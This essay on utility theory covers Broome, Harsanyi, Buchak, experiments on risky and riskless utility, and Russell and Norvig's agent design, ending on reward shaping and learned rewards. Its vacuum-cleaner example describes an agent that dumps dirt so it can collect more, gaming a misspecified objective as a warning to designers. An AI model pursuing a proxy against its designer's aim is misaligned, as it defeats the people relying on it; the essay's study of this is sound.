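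Given independence, the equivalence holds in both directions. Any bounded utility function that rises with the payoff can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and under mild continuity conditions it then has the form of a probability distribution for some target. So nobody can tell from an agent's preferences whether she is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting an uncertain target. This makes the target model very general but weakens it as an account of what utility is. The tea drinker's 0.6 for coffee becomes a 60% chance that coffee is good enough, but she knows what coffee tastes like, and there may be no hidden standard for her to be uncertain about. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things the target might stand for: the value of walking away from the decision, a threshold of ruin that the agent knows only roughly, or the sort of prize that someone in her position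 could fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them.

Where a real standard exists, such as a customer's requirement or the pass mark of an exam, the model yields a definite, testable prediction. An agent who learns that the target is 10, and wants only to meet it, should be indifferent between 10 and 30. If she still prefers 30, her utility was measuring something besides the chance of success.

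The translation is harder when there are several goals, though simple probability is sometimes enough. In one of Bordley and LiCalzi's examples, a house is worth buying if the price is reasonable, or if both the location and the facilities are good. If the price, location and facilities have independent probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 of being acceptable, the location and facilities are both good with probability 0.4, and the house is worth buying with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares this to engineering, where some systems fail if any part fails and others only if every part does.

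But *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that a utility function with several attributes can't always be rewritten in terms of targets. The wedding and the report illustrate part of the difficulty. Suppose we read their utilities as the chance of meeting an unknown standard that lists which of the two she has to do. Doing neither has a utility of 0, so the standard always lists at least one. The report alone is enough with probability 0.7, so that must be the probability that the standard lists only the report. Likewise, it must list only the wedding with probability 0.6. These can't both be true, because the probabilities add up to 1.3. One can avoid this by allowing standards that either one would meet, but then the model includes how the goals combine.

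### Satisfying a desire and feeling satisfied

"Satisfaction" can mean that the world is as a person wanted it to be, or it can mean a feeling. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but a person's desire can be satisfied without the person feeling satisfied. A novelist who wanted readers after her death may get them and feel nothing. Someone who has wanted a particular job for ten years may get it and be miserable by the second week.

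Utility based on desires or goals depends on whether the world is as the agent wanted, even in ways she will never learn about. Edgeworth's machine would record only her feelings. If a mother dies believing that her son is safe, when in fact he drowned that morning, the machine would show contentment to the end, although what she most wanted did not happen. Whether his death harmed her even though she never learned of it depends on what is good for a person, which is a separate question from what she felt or wanted.

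## Whether utility measures how good an outcome is

Many economists and some philosophers take a person's utility to measure how good an outcome is for her. Broome suspects that the double use of the word led them there. Someone who uses "utility" both for a person's good and for the number that represents her preferences can easily reason as follows:

- A rational person prefers the option with the greatest expected utility.
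- Utility is a person's good.
- So a rational person prefers the option with the greatest expected good.

The first line uses "utility" in its technical sense and the second uses it to mean welfare, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

Broome's main example of the mistake is Harsanyi. In 1975, Harsanyi wrote that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is a utility function, "as its name shows", so its main purpose is to indicate how much importance a person attaches to various goods. Broome replies that this doesn't follow from the name. The theory defines the function by its fit with choices under risk, which leaves open whether it also measures importance in any sense relevant to ethics.

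### A cautious violinist

Suppose a violinist can take a safe job in an orchestra or try for a solo career, which has an even chance of success. Suppose also that we can measure how good each life would be for her, and that failing as a soloist scores 0, playing in the orchestra 36, and succeeding as a soloist 100. She is cautious and ranks each option by the average square root of its possible outcomes' scores.

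| | Goodness | Utility (square root of goodness) |
|---|---|---|
| Fails as a soloist | 0 | 0 |
| Plays in the orchestra | 36 | 6 |
| Succeeds as a soloist | 100 | 10 |
| Average for the solo attempt | 50 | 5 |

She takes the orchestra job because it has the higher expected utility, 6 against 5, although the solo attempt has the higher expected goodness, 50 against 36. Moving from failure to the orchestra adds 36 units of goodness and 6 of utility, while moving from the orchestra to success adds 64 units of goodness but only 4 of utility. Anyone who used her utilities to measure how good these outcomes are for her would wrongly conclude that the first move is the larger improvement.

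Yet her preferences satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, as do those of anyone who maximises the average of some function of the outcomes. Her utilities also rank the three lives correctly from worst to best, and differ from goodness only in the sizes of the gaps between them.

The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes. If we square the utilities on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, the new scale describes the same choices, provided we average the square roots of its values. (For the violinist, the squared scale measures goodness.) Arrow concluded that von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale is convenient for describing behaviour under risk but has nothing to do with welfare. If society used that scale to decide how to divide income, the division would depend on people's tastes for gambling.

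Unlike the violinist, many people don't always prefer better outcomes to worse ones even when nothing is uncertain. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) says he brushed his teeth thoroughly twice a day for the sake of his dental health, until his dentist hinted that he was wearing them out. If the dentist was right, Broome preferred the option that was worse for him.

Broome uses an example to argue that even rational, well-informed people may not prefer what is better for them. A river is about to flood one side of a valley. Flood-control works would leave all the farmers modestly prosperous. Without the works, the farmers on one side will be ruined and those on the other will grow rich. Nobody has objective odds for which side will flood, and each farmer optimistically thinks the river will probably spare her own side, so they all prefer to go without the works. But going without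 can't be better for all of them, because if one side is likely to escape, the other is likely to be ruined.

Broome's remedy is to apply the axioms to what is better for a person instead of what she prefers. He thinks this relation satisfies them fairly well, and probably better than people's actual preferences do. The resulting utility function represents what is better for her, so false beliefs and odd tastes no longer distort it. However, this doesn't settle whether the gaps between utilities match how much better one life is than another. If the orchestra job is better for the violinist than the solo attempt, the function assigns 0, 6 and 10 to her three lives, not 0, 36 and 100.

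### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Closing this gap requires the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expected goodness. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have assumed it when he proposed averaging the logarithm of wealth. If it is true, the solo attempt is better for the violinist than the orchestra job, however cautious she feels. It would also follow that differences in the utility function representing what is better for her are proportional to differences in how good the outcomes are for her.

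Bernoulli wrote in Latin and called the thing to be averaged *emolumentum*. His translators chose "utility", but Broome thinks "benefit" or "good" would have been closer. Bernoulli had seen that $100 for certain can be better than even odds of $200 or nothing. He did not go on to say that a certain benefit can be better than even odds of twice that benefit or none.

The main objection to the hypothesis is that risk to a person's good may itself be bad for her. Suppose the goodness of her day equals the number of hours she spends thinking about philosophy. The hypothesis then implies that one certain hour is no better than even odds of two hours or none, but it is quite plausible that the certain hour is better. According to Broome, economists lost faith in expected utility theory in the first half of the twentieth century because it came with this unattractive assumption. Von Neumann and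 Morgenstern's axioms revived the theory without supporting the assumption.

Broome's argument for the hypothesis starts by suggesting that one improvement in a person's life is larger than another if it counts for more when the two are weighed against each other. Evaluating a gamble involves this kind of weighing. If the violinist takes the orchestra job instead of attempting a solo career, she avoids a possible loss and gives up an equally likely gain. If the job is better for her overall, the loss counts for more than the gain, so by this definition it is larger. On this view, the original figures of 0, 36 and 100 were wrong, and the goodness of her three possible lives is 0, 6 and 10.

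Broome admits that this argument is weak by itself. The solo attempt might be worse for her because risk is bad, rather than because she would lose more from failure than she would gain from success. To tell these explanations apart, we need to weigh the same improvements outside her own gambles.

Someone who thinks goodness has its own measure could instead defend maximising expected goodness as a rule for choosing. Wedgwood, in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, argues that rational choices maximise the expectation of a certain kind of goodness, not of utility as a measure of preference. He also warns against defining preference so that it automatically obeys the axioms. If "preferring" an option just meant expecting more money from it, people's preferences would obey the axioms, but utility would be redundant because money would already measure what they preferred. The same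 would be true if it meant expecting more goodness.

### From one person's risks to the division of goods

Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that connects the weighing of one person's risks with the weighing of different people's interests. Broome states it in terms of what is better, with three premises:

- What is better for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
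- If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall.

Given these premises, we can choose a utility function for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when it has a higher sum of everyone's expected utilities.

An example shows how attitudes to risk can affect the division of goods. Suppose two violinists have the same three possible lives, and it makes no difference overall who has which life. They could both play in the orchestra, or one could succeed as a soloist while the other fails. Suppose also, for the moment, that the cautious ranking is correct, so the safe orchestra job is better for each of them than an even gamble on success or failure.

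A coin toss could decide which of them succeeds and which fails. Each would face the even gamble, which is worse for her than the orchestra job, so by the third premise, two orchestra jobs are better overall than the coin toss. The toss always ends with one success and one failure, and it doesn't matter who has which, so by the second premise, the toss is exactly as good as one success and one failure. Two orchestra jobs are therefore better overall than one success and one failure.

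Two orchestra jobs have a total utility of 6 + 6 = 12, and a success and a failure have 10 + 0 = 10, so total utility favours the equal outcome. Total goodness would favour the unequal outcome, 100 against 72. If Bernoulli's hypothesis were true, the gamble would be better for each violinist than the orchestra job, and the same argument would show that the unequal outcome was better overall.

The hypothesis determines which moral theory the theorem supports. If the hypothesis is true, the theorem supports utilitarianism, on which only the total of people's good matters. If risk to a person's good is bad, the theorem supports prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Broome finds it surprising that the badness of inequality should exactly match the badness of risk, because fairness between people seems unrelated to one person's gambles.

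Harsanyi took the theorem to support utilitarianism. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which he called "V-values", and that people need not mean V-values when they talk about welfare. In the case of the two violinists, 12 is a sum of square roots of welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us act as good utilitarians while choosing our words to disguise it. Greaves quotes this reply in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* and notes that it doesn't answer Sen's question about whether V-values measure welfare.

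According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), Sen's objection became better known after the economist John Weymark surveyed the debate in 1991. They add that economists who already rejected utilitarianism on principle tended to endorse the objection without examining it further.

Greaves accepts a complaint about units, which she separates from Sen's objection. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has no common unit for different people, so anyone applying the theorem has to choose a unit for each person. Even if differences in each person's utility are proportional to differences in her wellbeing, the theorem establishes only that overall good is a weighted sum of people's wellbeing, in which one person's wellbeing could count twice as much as another's. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality, like the one about the two violinists.

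Broome thinks the theorem greatly strengthens his argument for Bernoulli's hypothesis. The figures 0, 6 and 10 now determine both how good the violinist's gambles are for her and how much her interests count when weighed against other people's. If amounts of good are whatever counts in such weighings, it becomes more plausible that these figures measure her good. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, extends the argument to weighing good at different times in a life. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, considers a related proposal by Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse. He grants that the proposal draws on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but finds it inadequate as a normative argument.

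Prioritarians have to resist Broome's argument, and to do so they need a measure of wellbeing that doesn't come from gambles. Greaves (2015) argues in *Antiprioritarianism* that stating their view in terms of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility instead produces an entirely different theory, one that gets no support from the intuition that the worse off have priority.

### Whether wellbeing has a scale of its own

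Sen's objection assumes that there is a fact about how much better one life is than another, independent of anyone's attitude to gambles. He said that his welfare numbers reflected his introspection about levels of welfare and the gaps between them. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi may have thought a quantity meaningless unless someone could say how to measure it. She considers this standard too strict, since physicists can't define mass by a measurement without using other theoretical terms. But she thinks introspection is not enough to show that a question has an answer.

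She proposes that the word "wellbeing" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. She compares it to the word "big". Suppose someone storing cubic packages asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume. We can tell which of two cubes is bigger without choosing between these meanings. Similarly, people may have known which lives were better without there being any fact about how much better.

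If so, Harsanyi gave the vague word "wellbeing" one of the precise meanings it could have, rather than confusing wellbeing with utility. He then showed that on this meaning the utilitarian formula is correct, at least up to the weights. Greaves holds only tentatively that "wellbeing" was vague in this way. Her proposal also makes Harsanyi's conclusion weaker than it sounds, because it shows only that equality has no value in itself when we measure wellbeing by what is better under risk.

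Much therefore depends on whether wellbeing has another scale. Greaves knows of three suggestions that don't rely on lotteries. The first two assume that wellbeing is happiness. If happiness comes in smallest steps, we could count the steps between two states, but it may not have smallest steps. We could also use the natural units of whatever brain process makes people happy, such as the firing rate of certain neurons, but nobody has established which process to measure. The third suggestion is to find parts of a life that contribute to its value independently of each other, and choose the scale on which their contributions add up. But the parts may not be independent. The value of a good education, for example, may well depend on a person's health.

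Kahneman and colleagues derived a pain scale from trade-offs between intensity and duration. This scale follows the third suggestion, with moments as the parts. Anyone who accepts their axioms and thinks that only pleasure and pain matter can measure wellbeing without using gambles. For that person, Sen's question has an answer, and Bernoulli's hypothesis could turn out to be false.

### Disputes about the premises

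The theorem also has critics who reject its premises. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that what is better overall satisfies the axioms. His objection resembles the case of the mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to one of her children. In the case of the two violinists, he could say that a coin toss is fairer than choosing one of them to succeed, and so better than either result. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz instead rejects the premise that what is better for everyone is better overall.

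The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve argue that we should not treat a risk to one person like a conflict between two. Someone who risks a loss for the sake of a gain would bear the loss or enjoy the gain herself, whereas a gain at another person's expense raises a question of fairness. Broome replies that the three premises imply that the two cases match, so anyone who denies this must say which premise is false.

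*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains that when people disagree about probabilities, as the farmers in the valley do, no social ranking can both satisfy the axioms and respect everyone's preferences. This is a problem for the theorem if we state it in terms of preferences. Stating it in terms of what is better avoids the problem, because whoever judges what is better for the farmers has to use a single set of probabilities for all of them.

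### Buchak's alternative

Expected utility theory can describe the violinist's caution only by assigning smaller differences in utility between her better outcomes, as it does for caution about money. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), Lara Buchak argues instead that people can value outcomes exactly in proportion to their goodness and still be cautious, because they give less weight to improvements they may not get.

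Buchak's theory adds a risk function r, which turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. For a gamble that yields a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the value is

u(worse) + r(p)·[u(better) − u(worse)].

The worse outcome counts in full because the person will get at least that much. The possible improvement, which has probability p, gets weight r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25.

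Suppose the violinist's utilities are now equal to goodness, at 0, 36 and 100, and her risk function is p². The solo attempt has a value of 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25 and the orchestra job has a value of 36, so she still takes the job. We can't tell from this choice alone whether she is following Buchak's rule or maximising the average square root of goodness.

A second choice can distinguish between them. Suppose the violinist has an even chance of winning a competition, and winning would guarantee her success as a soloist. If she loses, she will either take the orchestra job or attempt a solo career, and she must commit to one of these plans before the competition. The first plan gives her a 0.5 chance of 100 and a 0.5 chance of 36. The second gives her a 0.75 chance of 100 and a 0.25 chance of 0.

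| | Average square root of goodness | Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestra job | 6 | 36 |
| Solo attempt | 5 | 25 |
| Orchestra job if she loses the competition | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8 | 36 + 0.25 × 64 = 52 |
| Solo attempt if she loses the competition | 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 | 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25 |

She keeps to the orchestra job if she is averaging square roots, but switches to the solo attempt if she is following Buchak's rule. She switches because the competition has cut her chance of failure from a half to a quarter, and this risk function gives the last quarter of a probability less weight than the last half. Switching violates Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option does not change which is preferred, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits her preferences.

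Buchak's rule can also fit Allais's choices, where many people take $2,400 for certain but then prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400. With more than two outcomes, the rule weights each improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose utility equals money and r(p) is p to the power of 1.3. In the first choice, the gamble is worth about 2,392, less than the certain $2,400. In the second, the 33 tickets for $2,500 are worth about 592 and the 34 tickets for $2,400 about 590.

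Because her preference switches, the violinist will abandon her own plan unless she can bind herself to it. Before the competition, she plans to attempt a solo career if she loses. If she does lose, she faces her original choice and prefers the orchestra job, 36 to 25. Someone who averages square roots never has this problem, which is a reason to think that rationality requires Independence. A defender of Buchak can reply that it makes sense for the violinist to be more cautious after losing, because her chance of failure has risen from a quarter to a half.

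If the violinist switches, we learn that she isn't maximising expected utility, but not that her utilities measure goodness. Buchak's utilities, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are numbers that fit a person's choices, and they could equally measure how strongly the violinist desires each life. If she doesn't switch, we can't tell from her choices whether the lives have a goodness of 0, 6 and 10 and she is neutral about risks to goodness, or a goodness of 0, 36 and 100 and she is cautious about them.

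If Buchak's rule describes what is better for a person, the first premise of Harsanyi's theorem is false. But the theorem's general idea may still hold. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) proves related theorems in which a single ranking of prospects for individuals determines the ranking for society.

### Experiments with and without risk

Psychologists and economists can't observe how good an outcome is, but they can check whether the utilities they infer from gambles match those people report without gambles. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, compared the two in 50 economics students in France. They dropped three students who seemed not to understand the instructions.

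The experimenters first measured utility from choices between gambles. One gamble gave each student a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The other gave a one-third chance of a larger prize and otherwise 1,000. (A dollar was worth about six francs.) The experimenters adjusted the larger prize until the student was indifferent between the gambles. They then replaced the 5,000 francs with that prize, found the next prize the same way, and repeated this until they had six steps. The first prize they found averaged 8,048 francs.

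Each step makes up for the same loss, a two-thirds chance of getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, so the steps are equal in utility. They are still equal if the student gives the one-third chance a weight other than 1/3, because the weight is the same at every step.

The experimenters then measured utility without gambles. They asked each student for an amount that was preferable to her first prize by as much as that prize was preferable to 5,000 francs, and built up the remaining steps in the same way. The averages, in francs, were as follows:

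| Utility | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The differences between the two methods were not statistically significant, with p-values from 0.118 to 0.211. But the students varied widely, and the averages from direct judgements were higher at every step after the first, by about 12% at the top. The data are therefore compatible with a single scale, but they don't rule out a modest difference.

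The method might also have produced the agreement. Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that choosing between gambles may lead people to compare steps anyway, since each choice sets a larger prize against a fixed loss. They therefore gave 34 of the students a different task, naming the certain amount they considered as good as a gamble between 5,000 francs and their own top prize, which averaged 26,810 francs.

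If the students were maximising expected utility, the certain amount should have a utility equal to the chance of the top prize. When that chance was one-third, the certain amount averaged 10,011 francs, which was not significantly different from the 11,002 francs estimated from the earlier gambles to have a utility of 1/3. When the chance was two-thirds, the certain amount averaged 13,329 francs, significantly less than the 18,023 francs estimated to have a utility of 2/3. Expected utility theory therefore can't fit all of the students' choices with one utility function.

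The conflict disappears if people underweight a two-thirds chance. Earlier research had found that people on average treat a probability of 1/3 as about 1/3, but a probability of 2/3 as only about 0.51. This gives 13,329 francs a utility of 0.51, close to the result from the earlier gambles, which gave 14,244 francs a utility of 0.5. With this correction, all four sets of measurements agreed. The correction comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. For gambles between two gains, prospect theory uses the same formula as Buchak's theory, but it is meant to describe how people actually choose, whereas Buchak's theory is about which choices are rational.

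Earlier researchers had often reported that risky and riskless utility differ. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, those researchers had all assumed expected utility theory when they analysed the gambles, and their different methods of measuring risky utility gave results that differed from each other about as much as risky utility differed from riskless utility. Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) ran a health experiment in which the outcomes were percentages of time spent with migraine, and they also found similar results for the two kinds of utility after correcting for probability weighting.

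These results suggest that some of people's caution about money comes from how they treat probabilities, so utilities inferred under expected utility theory exaggerate how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them. But all the choices were hypothetical, because the sums were too large for the experimenters to pay out. Abdellaoui and colleagues also applied the same average probability weights to everyone, and they found nothing significant when they analysed students individually. Finally, the students reported how strongly they preferred various sums of money, and a person can strongly prefer something that does her little good.

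## The utility function an agent computes with and the performance measure it is judged by

An engineer can program a robot to compute a number for each option and choose the option with the highest number. The function that computes these numbers is an internal utility function. The engineer can read it in the code, so nobody has to infer it from the robot's choices. The engineer will also have some standard for how well the robot does its job, and the utility function may not match that standard.

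The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes the utility function an agent computes with from the performance measure it is judged by. It defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on those surroundings. Russell and Norvig accept that a pocket calculator then counts as an agent that displays "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =", though viewing it this way hardly helps anyone understand calculators.

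### The agent function and the agent program

Russell and Norvig's running example is a robotic vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. At each step it senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and then it moves left, moves right, sucks or does nothing. The agent function assigns an action to every possible history of percepts, meaning everything the sensors have registered so far. For example, a cleaner might suck whenever its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Part of its agent function looks like this:

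| History of percepts | Action |
|---|---|
| A, clean | Move right |
| A, dirty | Suck |
| B, clean | Move left |
| B, dirty | Suck |
| A, clean; then B, dirty | Suck |

Anyone who could try every percept history could write down the whole agent function without opening the machine. The agent program is what produces the actions inside the machine. With four possible percepts at each step, there are 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 histories of up to ten percepts. A program that looked up its actions in a table would need an entry for each history, but a program with two rules behaves identically.

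*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's first edition (1995), illustrates the same point with square roots. A calculator could store a table of roots, or start with a guess z for the root of x and repeatedly replace z with z − (z² − x)/(2z). For the root of 2, a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. The two calculators display the same digits, so a user can't tell which program is running. Likewise, a cleaner that computes utilities may behave exactly like one that follows two rules and has no utility function.

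### The performance measure

A performance measure scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through while the agent acts. Russell and Norvig hold that machines have no desires or preferences of their own, so at first the measure exists only in the mind of the designer or the users. The third edition of their chapter *Intelligent Agents* explains that the measure scores states of the environment, not of the agent, because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could succeed perfectly by deluding itself. People do something similar when they fail to get something, such as a Nobel Prize, and decide that they never really wanted it.

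By their definition, an agent is rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and the knowledge built into it. The same agent can therefore be rational by one measure and irrational by another. Suppose both squares start dirty, the two-rule cleaner starts on A, and the measure awards a point for each clean square at the end of each of 1,000 steps. The cleaner cleans A, moves to B and cleans B. It earns 1 point for each of the first two steps and 2 points for each of the other 998, for a total of 1,998, the highest possible.

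But the cleaner then moves back and forth between two clean squares until time runs out, making 998 moves in all. If the measure also deducts a point for each move, the cleaner's score falls to 1,000. A cleaner that stopped once both squares were clean would score 1,997.

### The utility function as a working part

The two-rule cleaner can do well by the first measure without representing it, but other programs contain something like the measure. Russell and Norvig use an automated taxi to explain the difference. A taxi that brakes whenever it detects brake lights ahead is following a rule. A taxi with a goal, such as reaching the station, predicts where each turning leads and picks a route that gets there. We can send it somewhere else by changing the goal, whereas a taxi with fixed rules for each junction would need new rules.

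Like the goal of reaching a wedding by noon, this goal can't help the taxi trade speed against safety or weigh a likely delay against an unlikely one. A taxi with an internal utility function can do both. It estimates the state of the roads, predicts the possible results of each route, and takes the route with the highest expected utility. Suppose its utility is minus the trip time in minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28. The back roads always take 30 minutes, so their utility is −30, and the taxi takes the motorway. The taxi would follow the same procedure if the designer gave it a different utility function.

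In the fourth edition, as in the third, Russell and Norvig write that an agent's utility function "is essentially an internalization of the performance measure". They add that if the two agree, an agent that maximises its utility is rational by the external measure.

The utility function and the performance measure can rank outcomes in the same order and still disagree about gambles. Suppose the passenger has a train to catch and scores a 20-minute trip at 10, a 30-minute trip at 9 and a 60-minute trip at 0. Like the taxi, she ranks shorter trips higher. But by her scores the motorway has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the back roads have 9, so she would be better off on the back roads. The utility function and the measure are certain to agree about every gamble if the function is a positive multiple of the measure plus a constant, which is the same freedom that von Neumann and Morgenstern's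 scale allows. In any single decision, they only have to agree about which available option is best.

The utility function must also score the same things as the performance measure. The passenger may care about the whole trip, including how much the taxi shook her, but a utility function equal to minus the number of minutes measures only the trip's length. Russell and Norvig describe a taxi that could learn about this from its tips. If passengers it has shaken up leave no tip, and the taxi receives the loss as a penalty, it can adjust its utility function to count violent manoeuvres as bad.

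A taxi with a perfect utility function can still do badly if its probabilities are wrong. If it uses the passenger's own scores but puts the chance of a jam at 0.05 when the true chance is 0.2, it rates the motorway above the back roads, 9.5 to 9, even though the motorway has the lower expected score at the true chance. Russell and Norvig would still call the taxi rational if 0.05 was a sensible estimate given its evidence. In their example, someone crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner, but crossing was rational because its expected result was good.

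The taxi must also be able to find the best option. If it can take any of three turns at each of 20 junctions, it has about 3.5 billion routes to compare. Russell and Norvig say that perfect rationality is usually infeasible because the computation is too hard. So an agent with exactly the right utility function may still need shortcuts to act on it.

### A vacuum cleaner that counts dirt

A designer can easily write the wrong function. Suppose a cleaner stands on a single dirty square for ten steps, and on each step can suck up dirt, dump what it has collected, or rest. The designer wants a clean floor, so awards one point for each step that ends with the square clean. A cleaner that sucks up the dirt on the first step and then rests scores 10.

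Now suppose the designer programs the cleaner to maximise the amount of dirt it collects, counting one unit each time it cleans the square. It can collect a second unit only by dirtying the floor again, so it alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it. The floor is clean after steps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.

| | Cleans once and rests | Alternates between cleaning and dumping |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure: steps that end clean | 10 | 5 |
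| Internal utility function: units of dirt collected | 1 | 5 |

The first behaviour scores twice as high as the second on the designer's measure, but the second scores five times as high as the first on the internal function. The alternating cleaner makes no mistake by its internal function, since five units is the most any agent can collect in ten steps. It would need a different function to do what the designer wants, because better reasoning would only help it find the dirt faster.

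Both functions favour sucking on the first step, so a designer who watched only that step would notice nothing wrong. Their agreement also depends on what the machine can do. A cleaner that couldn't dump dirt might delay cleaning but would have no reason to do anything worse, since it would collect one unit whether it cleaned the floor on the first step or the last.

Russell and Norvig tell the story of the dumping cleaner to warn designers about their choice of measure. In a different version from 1995, a clever agent brings in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleans it up. They remarked that it is harder to determine how clean a floor is than to weigh the dirt. They generally advise basing the measure on what one wants to happen in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. By 2020 they also recommended building agents that are uncertain about the true measure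 and learn more about it over time. They found it somewhat remarkable that almost all AI research until very recently had assumed designers could specify the measure exactly and correctly.

### Differences that leave the best behaviour unchanged

An internal function can also differ from the measure without doing harm. The clearest results concern reinforcement learning, in which an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to make its total reward as large as possible. Later rewards usually count for less in this total. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes one step later, 0.81 if two steps later, and so on.

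Designers often add extra rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent rewarded only when it finishes a task may take a very long time to learn anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards always leave the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Their setting is a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action.

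The safe extra rewards have a simple form. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over a whole history that starts in state s₀ and never ends. On entering a state, the agent gains γ times its potential. On the next step it pays that potential back, and since the payment comes one step later, it is also worth γ times the potential. The two cancel. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the only term left is the very first payment:

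Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀).

This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it changes the total for every policy equally. If we treat the total reward of a history as its utility, adding F only adds a constant, which we already know doesn't change preferences.

We can apply this to the vacuum cleaner, now with no time limit and γ = 0.9. Cleaning once and then resting earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points for clean steps. Alternating between cleaning and dumping dirt earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.6561 + … = 5.26. Suppose the designer tries to speed up learning by adding a bonus of 2 for each cleaning. Resting then earns 12, because the cleaner collects the bonus only once, while alternating earns 15.79. The bonus therefore makes alternating the best policy.

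A safe version gives the clean state a potential of 2 and the dirty state a potential of 0. Cleaning then brings a bonus of 0.9 × 2 − 0 = 1.8, dumping brings a penalty of 2, and each step of resting on a clean floor brings a penalty of 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. With discounting, these bonuses and penalties add up to zero for both policies.

| Total discounted reward | Cleans once and rests | Alternates |
|---|---|---|
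| Points for clean steps only | 10 | 5.26 |
| With a bonus of 2 for each cleaning | 12 | 15.79 |
| With the potential-based bonus | 10 | 5.26 |

In the last version of the code, the cleaner's best policy is exactly what the designer wants, even though the cleaner receives a small penalty for every moment it spends on a clean floor.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the rewards that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy look best, unless it only multiplies them all by a positive number. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses without this form. A designer who knows the environment well can sometimes use other bonuses safely. In the example, a bonus of 1 for each cleaning gives 11 for resting and 10.53 for alternating, so resting is still best.

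### Internal rewards that help a limited learner

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may never find. A learner with limited time or memory may score higher on the designer's measure by maximising a different function.

Singh, Lewis and Barto made this idea precise in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They start with a set of possible reward functions, a set of environments with probabilities, and a fitness function F that scores an agent's whole lifetime. Each reward function r leads the agent to learn differently and so to have a different history h. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest expected fitness E[F(h)], and it need not resemble F.

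The first experiment used a simulated animal on a 6-by-6 grid, which barriers divided into four areas connected by gaps. One corner had food and another had water. These locations varied between environments but stayed fixed throughout a lifetime. Eating relieved the animal's hunger for one step. Drinking relieved its thirst, which then returned with probability 0.1 at each step. A thirsty animal couldn't eat. The animal gained one unit of fitness for every step without hunger, and water added nothing to fitness directly.

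The animal learned by a standard method called Q-learning. It kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward that would follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moved the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reward r it had just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over all actions b available in s′. Most of the time it took the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it took a random one.

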